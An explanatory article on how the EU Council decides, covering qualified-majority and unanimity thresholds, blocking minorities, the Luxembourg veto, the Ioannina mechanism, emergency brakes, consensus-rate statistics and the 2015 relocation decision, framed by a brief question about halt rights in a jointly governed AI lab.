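# How unused vetoes shape decisions in the EU Council, and what this suggests for halt rights in a joint AI lab

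## How the Council decides and who can stop it

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states adopt EU laws, most of them jointly with the European Parliament, and take decisions in fields such as foreign policy and taxation. It is separate from the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet. On most subjects a large majority of governments can outvote the rest, but on some sensitive subjects every government has a veto, meaning it can stop a decision alone.

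Governments have fought hard over these rules. In 1965 France boycotted the Council with the unspoken aim of preventing majority voting, which was due to become possible in certain fields on 1 January 1966. *Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* (2017), an editorial in the *European Constitutional Law Review*, recounts that the United Kingdom and Spain bargained in 1994 to preserve their power to block decisions before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined, and that Poland later insisted on a similar safeguard. The prospect of further enlargement has now reopened the argument. Yet the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS) reports in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* that ministers take most decisions without a formal vote. The rules may matter less than governments think, or they may influence negotiations even when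 nobody invokes them. The same question arises for a proposed advanced AI laboratory that several states would own and govern together. Would a right to halt a training run or a deployment work mainly because the other members expected its use and changed their plans in advance?

### From proposal to adoption

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A working party of officials from the member states first goes through the text, usually chaired by someone from the country that holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency. The proposal then goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies, and then to the ministers. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), Coreper must try to reach agreement itself before the ministers meet.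 Except in urgent cases, the presidency must take a draft law off the ministers' agenda if Coreper has not finished examining it in time.

Nobody votes in a working party. The ambassadors in Coreper do not vote on legal acts either, because only ministers can, but they may indicate how their ministers intend to vote. The Council of the EU's guide *How does the Council vote?* calls this an "indicative vote", and the presidency uses it to judge whether a text is ready. If not, the presidency can redraft the text and bring it back. For instance, on 29 October 2025 the ambassadors began work on an amendment to the European Climate Law and agreed to return to it two days later with a revised presidency text, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record, Permanent Representatives Committee* (2025).

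Another file from the same weeks, a change to the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation, took longer. Coreper discussed it in October. The *Summary Record* for 12 November 2025 shows that the committee began preparing a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament but postponed the matter, and the *Summary Record* for 19 November 2025 shows that it then agreed on the mandate. Much of the bargaining among governments was therefore over before any minister could vote on a final law.

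Once the presidency finds that there is agreement, it closes the discussion and puts the file on the ministers' agenda as an "A item", which they can approve without debate. Files that still need debate are "B items". Ministers adopted a change to the rules for European Parliament elections only six days after Coreper approved it on 20 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). A minister can add a statement to the minutes of an A item. A single minister or the Commission can also have the item taken off the agenda, unless the Council decides otherwise. One government can therefore use such a request to reopen the discussion, but not to prevent the decision.

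The Council votes on the initiative of its president, the minister in the chair. A member state or the Commission may ask for a vote, but the president has to open it only if a majority of the Council's members, currently 14 governments, agree. Presidencies have good reasons to avoid a vote and several ways of doing so.

### Thresholds and blocking minorities

The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU's page *Qualified majority*. When the Commission has made the proposal, two conditions apply together:

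- at least 55% of the member states must vote in favour, which is 15 of the present 27;
- those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

Opponents can therefore block a proposal in two ways. Any 13 states can do it, because only 14 then remain in favour. A smaller group can do it if it represents more than 35% of the EU's population, but Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union requires a blocking minority to include at least four Council members. If fewer than four states oppose the text, the qualified majority counts as reached even when the supporters represent less than 65% of the population.

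The population shares for 2026 show how much this last clause matters. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427 amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) lists Germany at 18.47% of the EU's population, France at 15.18% and Italy at 13.19%. Together they have 46.84%, well above 35%, and the other 24 states have only 53.16%. If these three alone oppose a proposal, it still passes, because three states are too few to block it. If Malta joins them, with 0.13% of the population, the proposal fails.

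| States that withhold support | Their share of population | Share of the other states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.84% | 53.16% | Adopted |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 46.97% | 53.03% | Blocked |
| Germany, France, Luxembourg, Malta | 33.93% | 66.07% | Adopted |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.57% | 90.43% | Blocked |

Malta matters in this example almost entirely because it is the fourth state. A large state that wants to block a law by population needs three partners, and one or two of them may be very small, provided the group together has more than 35% of the EU's population.

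Under qualified majority, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because only the number of states in favour and the population they represent count. Under unanimity, Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) provides that abstentions do not prevent the Council from adopting an act. Suppose that 14 governments vote for a text and 13 abstain. The text fails under qualified majority. It passes under unanimity, which applies to harmonising indirect taxes, although a single vote against would have stopped it.

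Unanimity also covers most of foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and parts of justice and social policy, as the Council of the EU's page *Unanimity* sets out. The ministers must also be unanimous to amend a Commission proposal if the Commission objects, even when a qualified majority could adopt the proposal unchanged. A single government that likes the Commission's text can therefore block any amendment that the Commission rejects.

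Two other thresholds apply less often. If a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, the qualified majority rises to 72% of the member states, or 20 of 27, and the population condition stays the same. For procedural matters, a simple majority of 14 states is generally enough.

### Consensus, unanimity and decisions without a vote

Unanimity is a legal threshold, while consensus means that ministers adopt a text and nobody goes on record against it, whatever the threshold was. Most laws that need only a qualified majority still pass by consensus. Authors disagree about whether an abstention breaks consensus, and the answer affects any count of how often the Council agrees. Under qualified majority, an abstention can fairly be counted as opposition because, like a vote against, it doesn't count toward the majority. Under unanimity, a government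 that abstains has chosen to let the text pass.

Ministers can approve an A item without discussing it or raising their hands, but the Council publishes voting results for the laws it adopts, including each state's position. "Without a formal vote" can therefore mean that the chair saw no need to count votes, and the phrase alone does not show that every government was content.

The Council can also adopt a text without a vote. Under the "silence procedure", the presidency circulates a text and sets a deadline, and the Council adopts the text if no member objects by then. The Council's Rules of Procedure limit this to a few uses, among them replies to questions from members of the European Parliament, appointments to two advisory committees and the implementation of agreed foreign policy. The deadline for the first two is normally three working days. A single objection prevents adoption by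 this route, but the Council can still take the matter up in another way.

### Three ways to slow or stop a majority

When a decision needs only a qualified majority, a government without a blocking minority can still use three devices, one informal and two based on written rules.

The Luxembourg veto is an informal commitment by some member states to help block a majority decision when one of them invokes a vital interest. Together these states form a blocking minority, even though perhaps only one of them objects to the substance of the decision.

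An emergency brake is a treaty clause that lets one state suspend a majority procedure and send the draft law to the European Council. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has such clauses in Article 48, on social security for people who work in another member state, Article 82, on criminal procedure, and Article 83, on the definition of serious crimes.

The Ioannina mechanism, named after the Greek town where ministers agreed on the first version in 1994, requires the Council to keep discussing a text when its opponents come close to a blocking minority. Since April 2017, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009) has set the threshold at 55% of the population, or 55% of the number of states, needed for a blocking minority.

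The Ioannina threshold is about 19% of the EU's population, so Germany and Finland could reach it together. Doing so would gain them time, because the Council must then do all in its power to find a satisfactory solution "within a reasonable time", but the majority could still decide in the end. An emergency brake is much stronger, and a single state can use it, but only on the few subjects that the treaty names.

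The Luxembourg veto has no such limit on subject, so it depends heavily on which other governments are willing to help. *Not dead yet* names France, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece among the states involved, says they could normally muster a blocking minority, and leaves open what Britain's departure would mean. The 2026 population figures partly answer that question. The remaining five have 30.86% of the EU's population, about four points short of a blocking minority. They could still block a decision if Poland, with 8.29%, invoked its vital interest, but if Hungary did, with 2.11%, they would need another government to join them. In any case, governments seldom trigger the commitment.

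### The shadow of the veto and the shadow of the vote

In 1991 the legal scholar Joseph Weiler coined two phrases for how such powers influence talks in which nobody uses them. The first, the "shadow of the veto", describes the two decades after the Luxembourg Compromise of January 1966, which ended the French boycott. The Compromise settled little on paper. Where very important interests were at stake, five of the six governments promised to try, within a reasonable time, to find solutions that all could adopt, while France held that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. In practice ministers went well beyond either position and sought consensus on nearly everything, even when no such interest was at stake. Each government knew that any other could stop a text, so the text had to be acceptable to the least willing of them.

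The "shadow of the vote" began with the Single European Act, a treaty revision that took effect in 1987 and extended majority voting to most of the legislation needed for the single market. The Council also changed its rules of procedure that year so that a majority of members could require the president to open a vote. Ministers still decided mostly by consensus, but a lone opponent now knew that the others could go ahead without it. Under the shadow of the veto, an opponent can hold out for as long as it likes, and supporters of the law must offer it something, but if it holds out too long under the shadow of the vote, they may form a majority and no longer need to offer anything. The Commission also gains, because it can alter its own proposal until a majority supports it, whereas ministers need unanimity to alter the proposal against the Commission's wishes.

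Scholars disagree about whether the threat of a vote has replaced the threat of a veto in the Council. The historian Luuk van Middelaar considers the move to majority voting almost complete wherever the treaties provide for it. *Not dead yet* argues that both threats now affect negotiations: ministers know that a vote is possible, but when they seriously consider outvoting a state on a vital interest, they also have to consider that its allies may help it block the decision. A law that passes with 27 votes in favour fits either view, since in both cases governments would have settled their differences before the ministers met.

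## How often governments vote against or abstain

The Council held 97 public votes on laws from July 2025 to July 2026, according to *A year of Council votes* (von Ondarza, 2026). Every government taking part voted in favour in 52 of them, just over half. In another 19, at least one government abstained and none voted against. The remaining 26 had at least one vote against, and 14 of those had two or more.

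Von Ondarza, who heads EU research at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), compiled the figures from the Council of the EU's official register, *Results of public votes* (2026). The consensus rate for the period is 73% in this count, which does not treat abstentions as opposition. The rate reached 90% in some earlier years but was just above 70% in the first half of 2026, among the lowest in a decade. If abstentions count as opposition, the rate for the whole period is only 53.6%.

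### Comparing today's rate with older ones

Between 1994 and 2006 the Council adopted an average of 82% of each year's legislative acts by consensus. Häge (2012), in *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union*, calculated this average by combining two earlier series, one by Dorothee Heisenberg for the years to 2002 and one by Sara Hagemann and Julia De Clerck-Sachsse for 2003 to 2006. An act counts as contested if any government votes against it or abstains, but not if a government only attaches a critical statement to a vote in favour. The nearest counterpart today is therefore 53.6%, a fall of 28 points. The 73% figure is only nine points below the older average, but it uses a different definition.

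Enlargement had little effect on the rate in those years. Häge found that consensus became, if anything, slightly more common as the EU grew from 12 members to 25.

The evidence for the 1980s is thinner, because the Council did not have to publish its votes until December 1993. For *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, Novak searched the minutes in the Council's archives for 1988. That year the Council adopted about 320 acts that needed only a qualified majority. Opponents or abstainers are named in the minutes for 34 of them. For a dozen or so others, the minutes record only that the Council decided "by qualified majority", which meant that somebody had objected and did not want to be named. Together these make up about 14% of the acts. The share was almost the same in 2008, when 30 of 200 acts (15%) met with votes against or abstentions.

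The 1988 figure may be too low. Officials who worked in the Council before 1993 told Novak that the minutes did not record votes very rigorously. British members of Parliament asked for details of single market decisions and found that, between 1989 and 1993, the Council had adopted 91 of 233 (39%) against the stance of at least one state. But single market laws may have been more controversial than the rest. Of the 320 or so acts of 1988, 140 concerned agriculture, and governments openly contested only ten of those.

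The British figures come from *Voting in the Council of the European Union* (Van Aken 2012), a SIEPS report covering 1995 to 2010. Van Aken combined the Council's minutes, press releases, monthly summaries and statistics, which were often inconsistent with one another, and removed duplicates. The resulting database has 1,406 contested acts, about 20% of the total.

| Period | Acts counted | Share with no vote against and no abstention | Source |
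|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | About 320 acts under qualified majority | About 86% | Novak |
| 1994 to 2006 | Legislative acts, average of yearly rates | 82% | Häge |
| 1995 to 2010 | Legislative acts | About 80% | Van Aken |
| 2008 | 200 acts under qualified majority | 85% | Novak |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | 97 public votes | 53.6% | von Ondarza |

Part of the drop in the unanimous share in the last row probably comes from a difference in what the rows count. For 1995 to 2010, Van Aken counts 10,073 regulations, directives and decisions in the EU's law database, about 630 a year. The recent register has fewer than 100 votes a year. The type of act also matters, since governments in the older period contested about 4% of decisions, compared with 10% of directives and 11% of regulations. If fewer uncontroversial acts reach the register now, the unanimous share will be lower even if governments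 disagree no more than before. The choice of total also affects the result within a single database. The 1,406 contested acts would be no more than 14% of all 10,073 acts, instead of 20%.

Figures from a single register are a better guide to change. EUmatrix, a company that sells analyses of EU politics, examined more than 1,700 Council decisions from July 2009 to March 2025. Its *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* reports that more than 70% of decisions were unanimous between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic and the first phase of the war in Ukraine. The share then fell below 60%, lower than before the United Kingdom left the EU. *EU Council* (2026), an update covering all of 2025, describes the same trend. The company has an interest in presenting the Council as hard to predict, but its figures agree well with the 53.6% that followed.

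Unanimity has become less common since 2022, by at least ten percentage points. A fall of 28 points since the 1990s is much less certain. The latest figure is also based on few votes, so a different result on one act would change it by about one point.

*The 'Culture of Consensus' under Strain* (László 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University in Vienna, found less change in the preceding years. It covers 784 legislative acts from 2015 to 2023 and concludes that consensus largely survived the crises of that period. Dissent by groups of governments did grow, mainly among eastern governments trying to assemble a blocking minority. These findings are compatible with the decline that EUmatrix reports, since that came after 2022 and the thesis ends in 2023.

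### Shares of acts and shares of votes

An act counts as contested if at least one of the 27 governments votes against it or abstains. If 26 governments voted for every law in a year and one abstained each time, the consensus rate would be zero, even though governments voted in favour 96% of the time. The difference between these two measures explains much of the confusion about how consensual the Council is.

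In the SIEPS database, agreement over the same sixteen years is about 80%, 90% or 98%, depending on what is counted. Governments contested about 20% of acts. On those acts, about 90% of individual votes were still in favour, because usually only one or two states opposed them. Nobody dissented on the other 80% of acts, so dissent comes to roughly 2% of all votes. László cites the 90% as a consensus rate, higher than the one Häge found, but it covers only votes on contested acts.

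Dissent is also much more common per law than per vote if it includes critical statements attached to votes in favour. From May 2004 to December 2014, governments dissented in this broader sense in 3.5% of 32,756 votes on laws that needed a qualified majority. At least one government dissented on 514 of the 1,387 laws, or 37%.

Those two figures also show that dissent was concentrated on certain laws, where several governments objected together. There were about 24 recorded votes on each law. If every government had dissented at random in 3.5% of its votes, the chance of all 24 accepting a given law would have been about 43% (0.965^24), and about 57% of laws would have met with dissent, rather than the actual 37%.

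In the latest period, Hungary under Viktor Orbán dissented more than any other government but still voted with the rest 84% of the time. Most governments came much closer to 100%. It is still unusual for any one government to dissent, but contested acts have become common in the Council as a whole and made up almost half of the total that year.

### Votes against, abstentions and statements

A government that dislikes a text can vote against it, abstain, or vote in favour and add a critical statement. Governments treat voting against and abstaining differently, even when both have the same effect on the result. In the SIEPS database, 54% of dissenting votes were against and 46% were abstentions. Van Aken found that older member states preferred to vote against, while newer ones tended to abstain.

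An abstention is also harder to interpret. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Austria abstained twelve times, Belgium nine times and Bulgaria eight times. Von Ondarza attributes the Austrian and Belgian abstentions to disagreement inside the governing coalitions, and the Bulgarian and some of the Belgian ones to government crises. A coalition that cannot agree on a position may abstain on a text that half its ministers support. Counting every abstention as opposition therefore overstates how many governments disliked a law, while ignoring abstentions understates it.

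Critical statements are the mildest form of dissent, and most of the figures above leave them out. At least half of the recorded dissent between 2004 and 2014 consisted of statements attached to votes in favour. The outcome would have been different on only eight of the 514 laws if a government had voted against or abstained instead, so most of these governments were recording disagreement with a law they could not have stopped.

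Statements are also hard to count because coders have to decide which ones are critical. Two sets of coders read the same 1,019 statements from those years. One classed 674 as critical and the other 852, and they settled on 771 after meeting to resolve their differences. Governments sometimes add statements well before ministers vote. In early 2026, for example, the ambassadors in Coreper confirmed agreement on a regulation about vehicle design and scrapped cars, and the Council of the EU (2026) record lists statements by Germany and Slovakia alongside it. If both later vote in favour, the law will count as unanimous.

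### Which governments dissent most

To rank governments, von Ondarza switches to the stricter convention, which counts abstentions as well as votes against. On that measure Hungary comes first with fourteen, followed by Austria with twelve, Belgium and Slovakia with nine each, Bulgaria with eight and Germany with seven. If only votes against count, Spain and Sweden share second place behind Hungary, with five each, and Germany has four. Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania and Luxembourg voted in favour every time.

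France dissented only twice, but over the previous fifteen years it had dissented just three times in more than 1,500 votes. Large states seem to have no special protection from ending up in the minority. Von Ondarza reads such results, and contested votes like the one on the Mercosur trade agreement, as signs of a growing willingness to decide without every government's support.

The ranking was very different a generation ago. After adjusting for how long each state had been a member, Van Aken found that Germany and the United Kingdom each accounted for more than 7% of all dissent between 1995 and 2010. Sweden, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Italy came next, with 5% to 6% each. Hungary's share was 2.3%, below the average. In 1988, when the Council had twelve members, the most frequent dissenter was Spain, which had joined two years earlier and objected mainly to fisheries rules. How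 often a state dissents evidently depends on who governs it and what the Council is deciding, and it can change over time.

Governments have also become less likely to dissent alone. Before the enlargement of May 2004, only one state dissented on 59% of the contested acts in the SIEPS database. From then until 2010 the figure was 41%, and the share contested by three or more states rose from about 21% to about 40%. The new members did not form a bloc. Acts that only they contested made up 13% of the total, and most of those were contested by a single state.

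Even so, the losing side is normally small. Von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024) analysed the public votes since 2010 and found that the Council almost never outvotes a larger group of states. This is partly a result of the voting rules, because a blocking minority cannot be outvoted.

The subjects of dissent have also shifted. Agriculture, trade, the internal market and fisheries accounted for 64% of contested acts between 1995 and 2010, although the Council also passed many acts in some of these fields. More recently, EUmatrix finds that Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic dissent most on migration, civil liberties and the environment, while Sweden, the Netherlands and Austria most often resist the majority on the budget.

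### What the voting record leaves out

These percentages cover only proposals that reached a final vote, and almost all of those pass. When the presidency sees a blocking minority, it normally sends the text back for more negotiation instead of calling a vote. Van Aken found few failed votes between 1995 and 2010. One was on the Irish presidency's attempt in 2004 to settle the rules for an EU-wide patent. The decision required unanimity, and the presidency put its compromise to a vote after concluding that it had tried "all conceivable compromise solutions" on the translation of patents. Germany, France, Spain and Portugal voted against, and Italy abstained.

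Most unsuccessful proposals disappear without a public confrontation. Van Aken notes that the Council passed about 89% of the Commission's proposals between 1976 and 2009, so roughly one in ten failed or lapsed. If 89 proposals out of 100 become law and governments contest a fifth of those, then about 71 of the original 100 pass without open dissent, compared with the 80% in the voting record. This is a rough estimate, because the consensus rate and the passage rate cover periods that do not match exactly, and some proposals lapse for reasons unrelated to opposition. There is no comparable figure for proposals that the Commission never made because it expected a blocking minority, or for the concessions that turned an opponent into a supporter.

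The final vote also comes late. Officials told Novak that a government that has lost the argument can still join the majority between the ambassadors' agreement and the ministers' decision. That government then appears in the register as a supporter.

Another gap is that the Council does not publish all its votes. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, it has had to publish votes on legislation, but it withholds most others, including votes on sanctions and on its negotiating position toward the European Parliament. *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, by Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, describes the SWP database, which contained 1,635 public votes from 2010 to July 2025.

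As a result, the data cover majority voting much better than unanimity. About 90% of the votes in the SIEPS database fell under qualified majority and fewer than 5% under unanimity. In foreign and security policy, governments had to agree unanimously to make the result of a vote public. They first agreed to do this in February 2010, when the Council sent a military mission to train Somali soldiers while Denmark and the Netherlands abstained. The consensus rates above do not include cases where a government blocks a package of sanctions.

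## How often the vetoes behind majority voting are invoked

Anthony Teasdale estimated in 1993 that governments had used the Luxembourg veto "perhaps only 10 times" in the fifteen years after 1966. In the more than thirty years since then, there have been six best-documented cases, one of which was only a private sounding. The written devices have even fewer recorded uses, with one certain use of the Ioannina mechanism and no known use of an emergency brake.

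### How a vital interest becomes a veto

The treaties do not mention the Luxembourg veto, so there is no formal procedure for using it. A minister who expects to lose a vote tells the others that a vital national interest is at stake. They judge whether the interest is vital and whether it concerns the decision. If enough of them withhold their votes, there is no qualified majority, and the presidency must keep negotiating or drop the proposal. An ally can abstain without sharing the objection, and may get similar help when it invokes the veto itself.

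*Not dead yet* describes this support as almost automatic among the states committed to it, but stresses that no government can impose the veto on the rest. The commitment was never formally established, nor has it been abolished. Lawyers still disagree about the status of the Luxembourg Compromise, on which the commitment rests. *The Legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, lists possibilities ranging from a purely political arrangement to a form of customary law.

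### Six cases between 1982 and 2014

In May 1982 Britain tried to block the annual increase in farm prices until its partners reduced its contribution to the common budget. The presidency called a vote anyway. Denmark and Greece joined Britain in refusing to take part, but France and Ireland would not, because the interest Britain was defending had nothing to do with farm prices. A qualified majority required 45 of the 63 weighted votes, and the seven governments that went ahead had exactly 45. Ireland could have saved the British veto by withholding its three votes.

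Germany had always opposed the Luxembourg Compromise veto in principle, but in 1985 it used the veto against a small cut in cereal prices. Like France in 1966, it demanded that discussion continue without a vote until everyone agreed. This stopped the other ministers in the Council from deciding, but the Commission then made the cut under its own powers, so German farmers still faced the lower price.

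Two cases from 1999 are the best evidence that the veto outlived the Single European Act. One concerned a directive to give artists a share of the price whenever a dealer or auction house resold their work. The British government feared that sales would move from London to New York or Geneva, and it blocked the text. The Council adopted the directive two years later but gave countries that had no such right a long transition period, so Britain gained time and better terms. In the other case, France and Britain supported Spain against a directive on air safety. *Not dead yet* says that the commitment has several times produced a blocking minority when only one government had fundamental objections of its own.

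Poland's resistance to the reform of the EU sugar market in 2005 is weaker evidence that the veto still had force. The editorial cites how those negotiations went, but the ministers agreed on the reform that November.

The most recent case arose in the European Council, which can nominate the president of the Commission by qualified majority. In June 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, was about to lose the vote on Jean-Claude Juncker and asked informally whether appealing to a vital interest would stop the nomination. The French president, François Hollande, replied in public that a veto inherited from the Luxembourg Compromise would be justified for a choice that determined a country's future, but that this was only a discussion about the next president. Juncker was nominated, with only Britain and Hungary voting against him.

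Six cases are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate. In both 1982 and 2014, the allies refused to support Britain because they did not accept that the decision itself threatened something vital to it. The last clear success was in 1999.

### What the number of invocations can show

Teasdale thought that, beyond the ten invocations, the mere possibility of a veto held up hundreds of Commission proposals, because the Council did not adopt what one member opposed. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, argue that this widely repeated story rests on very little evidence. They agree, though, that counting invocations is the wrong test. A veto that works perfectly as a deterrent never appears in the record, just as nuclear weapons can deter without being used.

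Even the number of majority votes in those years is uncertain. A former Belgian ambassador put it at about 35 between 1974 and 1979, while Commission reports described majority voting as standard practice by 1977. At a meeting in Paris in December 1974, heads of government renounced the practice of requiring unanimous consent for every decision. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, then assured Parliament that no state would have to set aside important national interests because of a majority vote. Golub and Ovádek examined 1,616 Commission proposals from 1973 to 1976 and found that the Paris declaration had no significant effect. They conclude that the formal voting rules had worked more or less as written all along, so the declaration had little to change.

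Their archival work also shows that governments could avoid a majority vote by moving a proposal to unanimity. Between 1973 and 1976 the Commission based 21 proposals on farm tariffs on a treaty article that allowed majority voting. The Council moved 19 of them to unanimity, usually by citing a different article. On these proposals a government had no reason to appeal to a vital interest, because it already had a legal veto. Governments could therefore have blocked a good deal by other means even if they rarely invoked a vital interest.

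### The Ioannina mechanism

On 24 and 25 October 1995 the agriculture ministers discussed a scheme that would let governments compensate farmers for income lost when other members' currencies fell. Hansard (1995), the official record of the British Parliament, records the British minister, Douglas Hogg, saying that he invoked the Ioannina decision. Britain, Italy and Sweden opposed the proposal with 24 votes between them. They needed 26 of the 87 votes to block it, but only 23 to invoke the decision. An answer in the House of Lords, also in Hansard, confirms that invoking it placed an obligation on the Council. European Voice (1995), a Brussels newspaper, reported that this was the first time the decision had been used.

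Britain wanted the text to limit payments to farmers' genuine losses from currency movements. The farm ministers had agreed on the scheme in principle in June, as a condition of French support for other measures. According to an article held by European Sources Online, the Commission resisted any change because it feared that more specific wording would undermine its power to decide on legality. After the invocation, the Council adopted an amended proposal at the same meeting. The European Parliament's *National aid granted in compensation for losses of agricultural income* records that Britain abstained and Italy voted against, so Sweden seems to have changed sides. The mechanism led to further discussion and probably helped to obtain the amendments, but the majority still got its scheme.

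People soon forgot this episode. In 2007, when Poland was demanding a stronger version of the mechanism, the member of the European Parliament Jo Leinen said it had "never been used", as European Sources Online's *The reform treaty* reports. DW's *The EU Treaty* (2007) cites experts who knew of a single, unsuccessful attempt, in a dispute over Portuguese sardines. Hogg's statement from the time is better evidence than either recollection. The sardine case may have been a further use, but the British government, for one, had no central record of invocations or the reasons for them, according to an answer by its minister for Europe, David Lidington, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *EU Law* (2015).

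The first version of the Ioannina compromise lapsed when the Treaty of Nice took effect in 2003. No one is known to have invoked the current version, and *Not dead yet* considers it of little practical relevance. The original compromise may have served its main purpose before anyone could use it. Britain had gone to Ioannina to keep the blocking minority at 23 votes but found little support, and *European Voice* describes the compromise as a way for the British foreign secretary to retreat with honour.

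### The emergency brakes

No member state is known to have used the brakes in Articles 48, 82 and 83 either, although they have had many opportunities. Under Article 83 alone, the EU has set minimum rules in most of the ten areas of serious crime that the treaty lists.

How much a state gains by using a brake depends on the subject. *Union Policies and Internal Actions* sets out the brake for criminal law, which a government can use if it considers that a draft directive would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. This suspends the procedure for up to four months while the European Council looks for agreement. If there is none, nine or more states can go ahead among themselves, and the objecting state is exempt from the law but cannot block it for the others. The brake on social security is more powerful because the proposal falls if the European Council takes no action.

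There is no direct evidence that ministers softened drafts because of these clauses. *Exit, Voice and Consensus* (Öberg, 2021) reviewed the EU's criminal legislation and described the brake as a "quasi-veto", but concluded that majority rule, rather than general agreement, seemed to be driving decisions. If ministers had feared the brake on every file, they would have had to satisfy every government, and general agreement should have been the rule. The finding therefore counts against a strong effect across criminal legislation, though it does not rule out that ministers softened a few provisions because of the brake.

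Opt-outs also made the brake less necessary. A UK Government review of police and criminal justice cooperation lists the brake as a safeguard alongside protocols that let Britain decide whether to take part in measures. A government that can stay out of a law has little reason to block it. Similar clauses remain popular in reform plans. In 2022 SWP proposed pairing more majority voting with emergency clauses for core national interests, because many small and medium-sized states feared being regularly outvoted. Such a clause could matter a great deal when governments decide whether to give up unanimity, even if none of them uses it afterwards.

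### The relocation decision of 2015

On 22 September 2015 the interior ministers adopted a decision requiring member states to take in asylum seekers who had arrived in Italy and Greece. Together with a smaller scheme from the week before, it was meant to relocate 160,000 people. Hungary and Slovakia had tried to move the matter to the European Council, where leaders normally decide by consensus. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, argued that only a summit should settle how many people a country must accept. The ministers voted anyway, to widespread surprise. Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania voted against, and Finland abstained.

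None of the opponents invoked the Luxembourg veto. *Not dead yet* suggests that the eastern members had joined too late for the veto to be part of their political thinking. They would also have struggled to use it successfully. The four states and Finland had only about a tenth of the EU's population, so they would have needed help from at least one large government, and France and Germany both wanted the scheme.

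The losing governments instead refused to comply. Fico promised there would be no mandatory quotas on Slovak territory while he was prime minister. The Czech interior minister, Milan Chovanec, predicted that everyone would soon see that the emperor had no clothes. Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, called a referendum to endorse his refusal, but too few people voted for the result to be valid. Hungary and Slovakia also went to the European Court of Justice, which rejected their case in 2017.

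Poland had voted in favour, but a new government took office two months later and refused to take part. The Commission counted about 35,000 people relocated by the time the scheme ended, none of them to Hungary or Poland. In 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law, but the relocation decision had already expired, so the ruling could not lead to any relocations.

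### Whether a majority holds back because it cannot enforce

*Not dead yet* builds a general argument on this episode. The EU has no police or army, so it relies on national governments to carry out its laws. A government that defies a decision can lose in court and face a fine, but if it accepts those consequences, the EU can do nothing more. Governments must also be able to defend EU decisions at home, where voters identify much more with national institutions than with European ones. A majority that overrides a state on something fundamental therefore risks a public defeat. *Not dead yet* concludes that the EU "simply cannot afford" to do this, and that the Luxembourg veto is one expression of that limit.

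The argument failed to predict how ministers behaved in 2015. The four Visegrád countries (the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia) had jointly called quotas unacceptable weeks earlier, but the majority went ahead anyway. The argument better describes what ministers learned from the episode. After a summit in Bratislava a year later, the Belgian prime minister, Charles Michel, said he sensed a new understanding that a decision could not be imposed on a leader unable to defend it in parliament. Directly after the summit, Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, also appeared to back away from mandatory relocation.

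The migration laws of 2024 suggest that the lesson was limited. The majority was still willing to overrule its opponents, and it outvoted Hungary and Poland on the laws. But it no longer required them to take in asylum seekers, which they had refused to do. A state could pay or offer other support instead.

The failure of the 2015 scheme also supports the argument less than it first appears to. The quotas depended largely on population and wealth, so the four governments that voted against were responsible for only a small part of the 160,000. Even if they had fully complied, the total would have remained far below the target. The editorial itself says that hardly any member state carried out the decision, and it mentions other causes, such as the failure of the "hotspots", the centres for registering new arrivals in Italy and Greece. Open defiance may have made it easier for other governments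 to do little. But governments that had voted for the scheme were responsible for most of the missing relocations, and a veto for the minority would not have addressed that.

The argument is strongest where a decision needs money or action from every state. During the euro crisis, governments set up their main rescue funds outside the EU framework. The permanent fund was based on a separate treaty that national parliaments had to approve. *Not dead yet* interprets this as an admission that EU institutions lacked the authority to commit national taxpayers to such large liabilities, even though EU law might have allowed it.

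### Is the Luxembourg veto dead?

Teasdale (1993), in "The Life and Death of the Luxembourg Compromise", is among those who think the veto ended when governments accepted majority voting after the Single European Act. The German legal scholar Rudolf Streinz considers the Compromise obsolete because the treaties now offer the Ioannina mechanism and the emergency brakes instead. Van Middelaar (2008), in *Spanning the River*, takes a similar view and also points to the European Council, where leaders settle the most sensitive questions by consensus before ministers vote. On this account, governments have accepted since 1987 that they can be outvoted even on important matters.

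*Not dead yet* replies that governments can generally accept voting and still allow a rare exception. It cites the 1999 cases and Hollande's answer in 2014, which rejected Cameron's claim without denying that such a veto existed. It also cites a German Constitutional Court judgment of June 2016. The court held that when EU institutions exceed their powers or threaten Germany's constitutional identity, the German government should resist, if need be by appealing to the Luxembourg Compromise. The German lawyer Matthias Ruffert dismissed that passage as a reference to a Eurosceptic fossil, better left for the judges' coffee break. Bajon (2025), in *Informal decision making in the European community under the Luxembourg Compromise*, returned to the older history using archives in several countries. The publisher's description of the book also presents the rationale of the veto as still alive.

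Much of this dispute depends on what "the veto" means. The editorial is right if it means that a majority hesitates to override a state whose cooperation it needs, and the retreat from mandatory relocation supports that claim. But "the veto" can also mean a working promise among certain governments to block decisions for one another, and the evidence for that after 1999 is weak. The relocation case provides none, since nobody invoked the promise.

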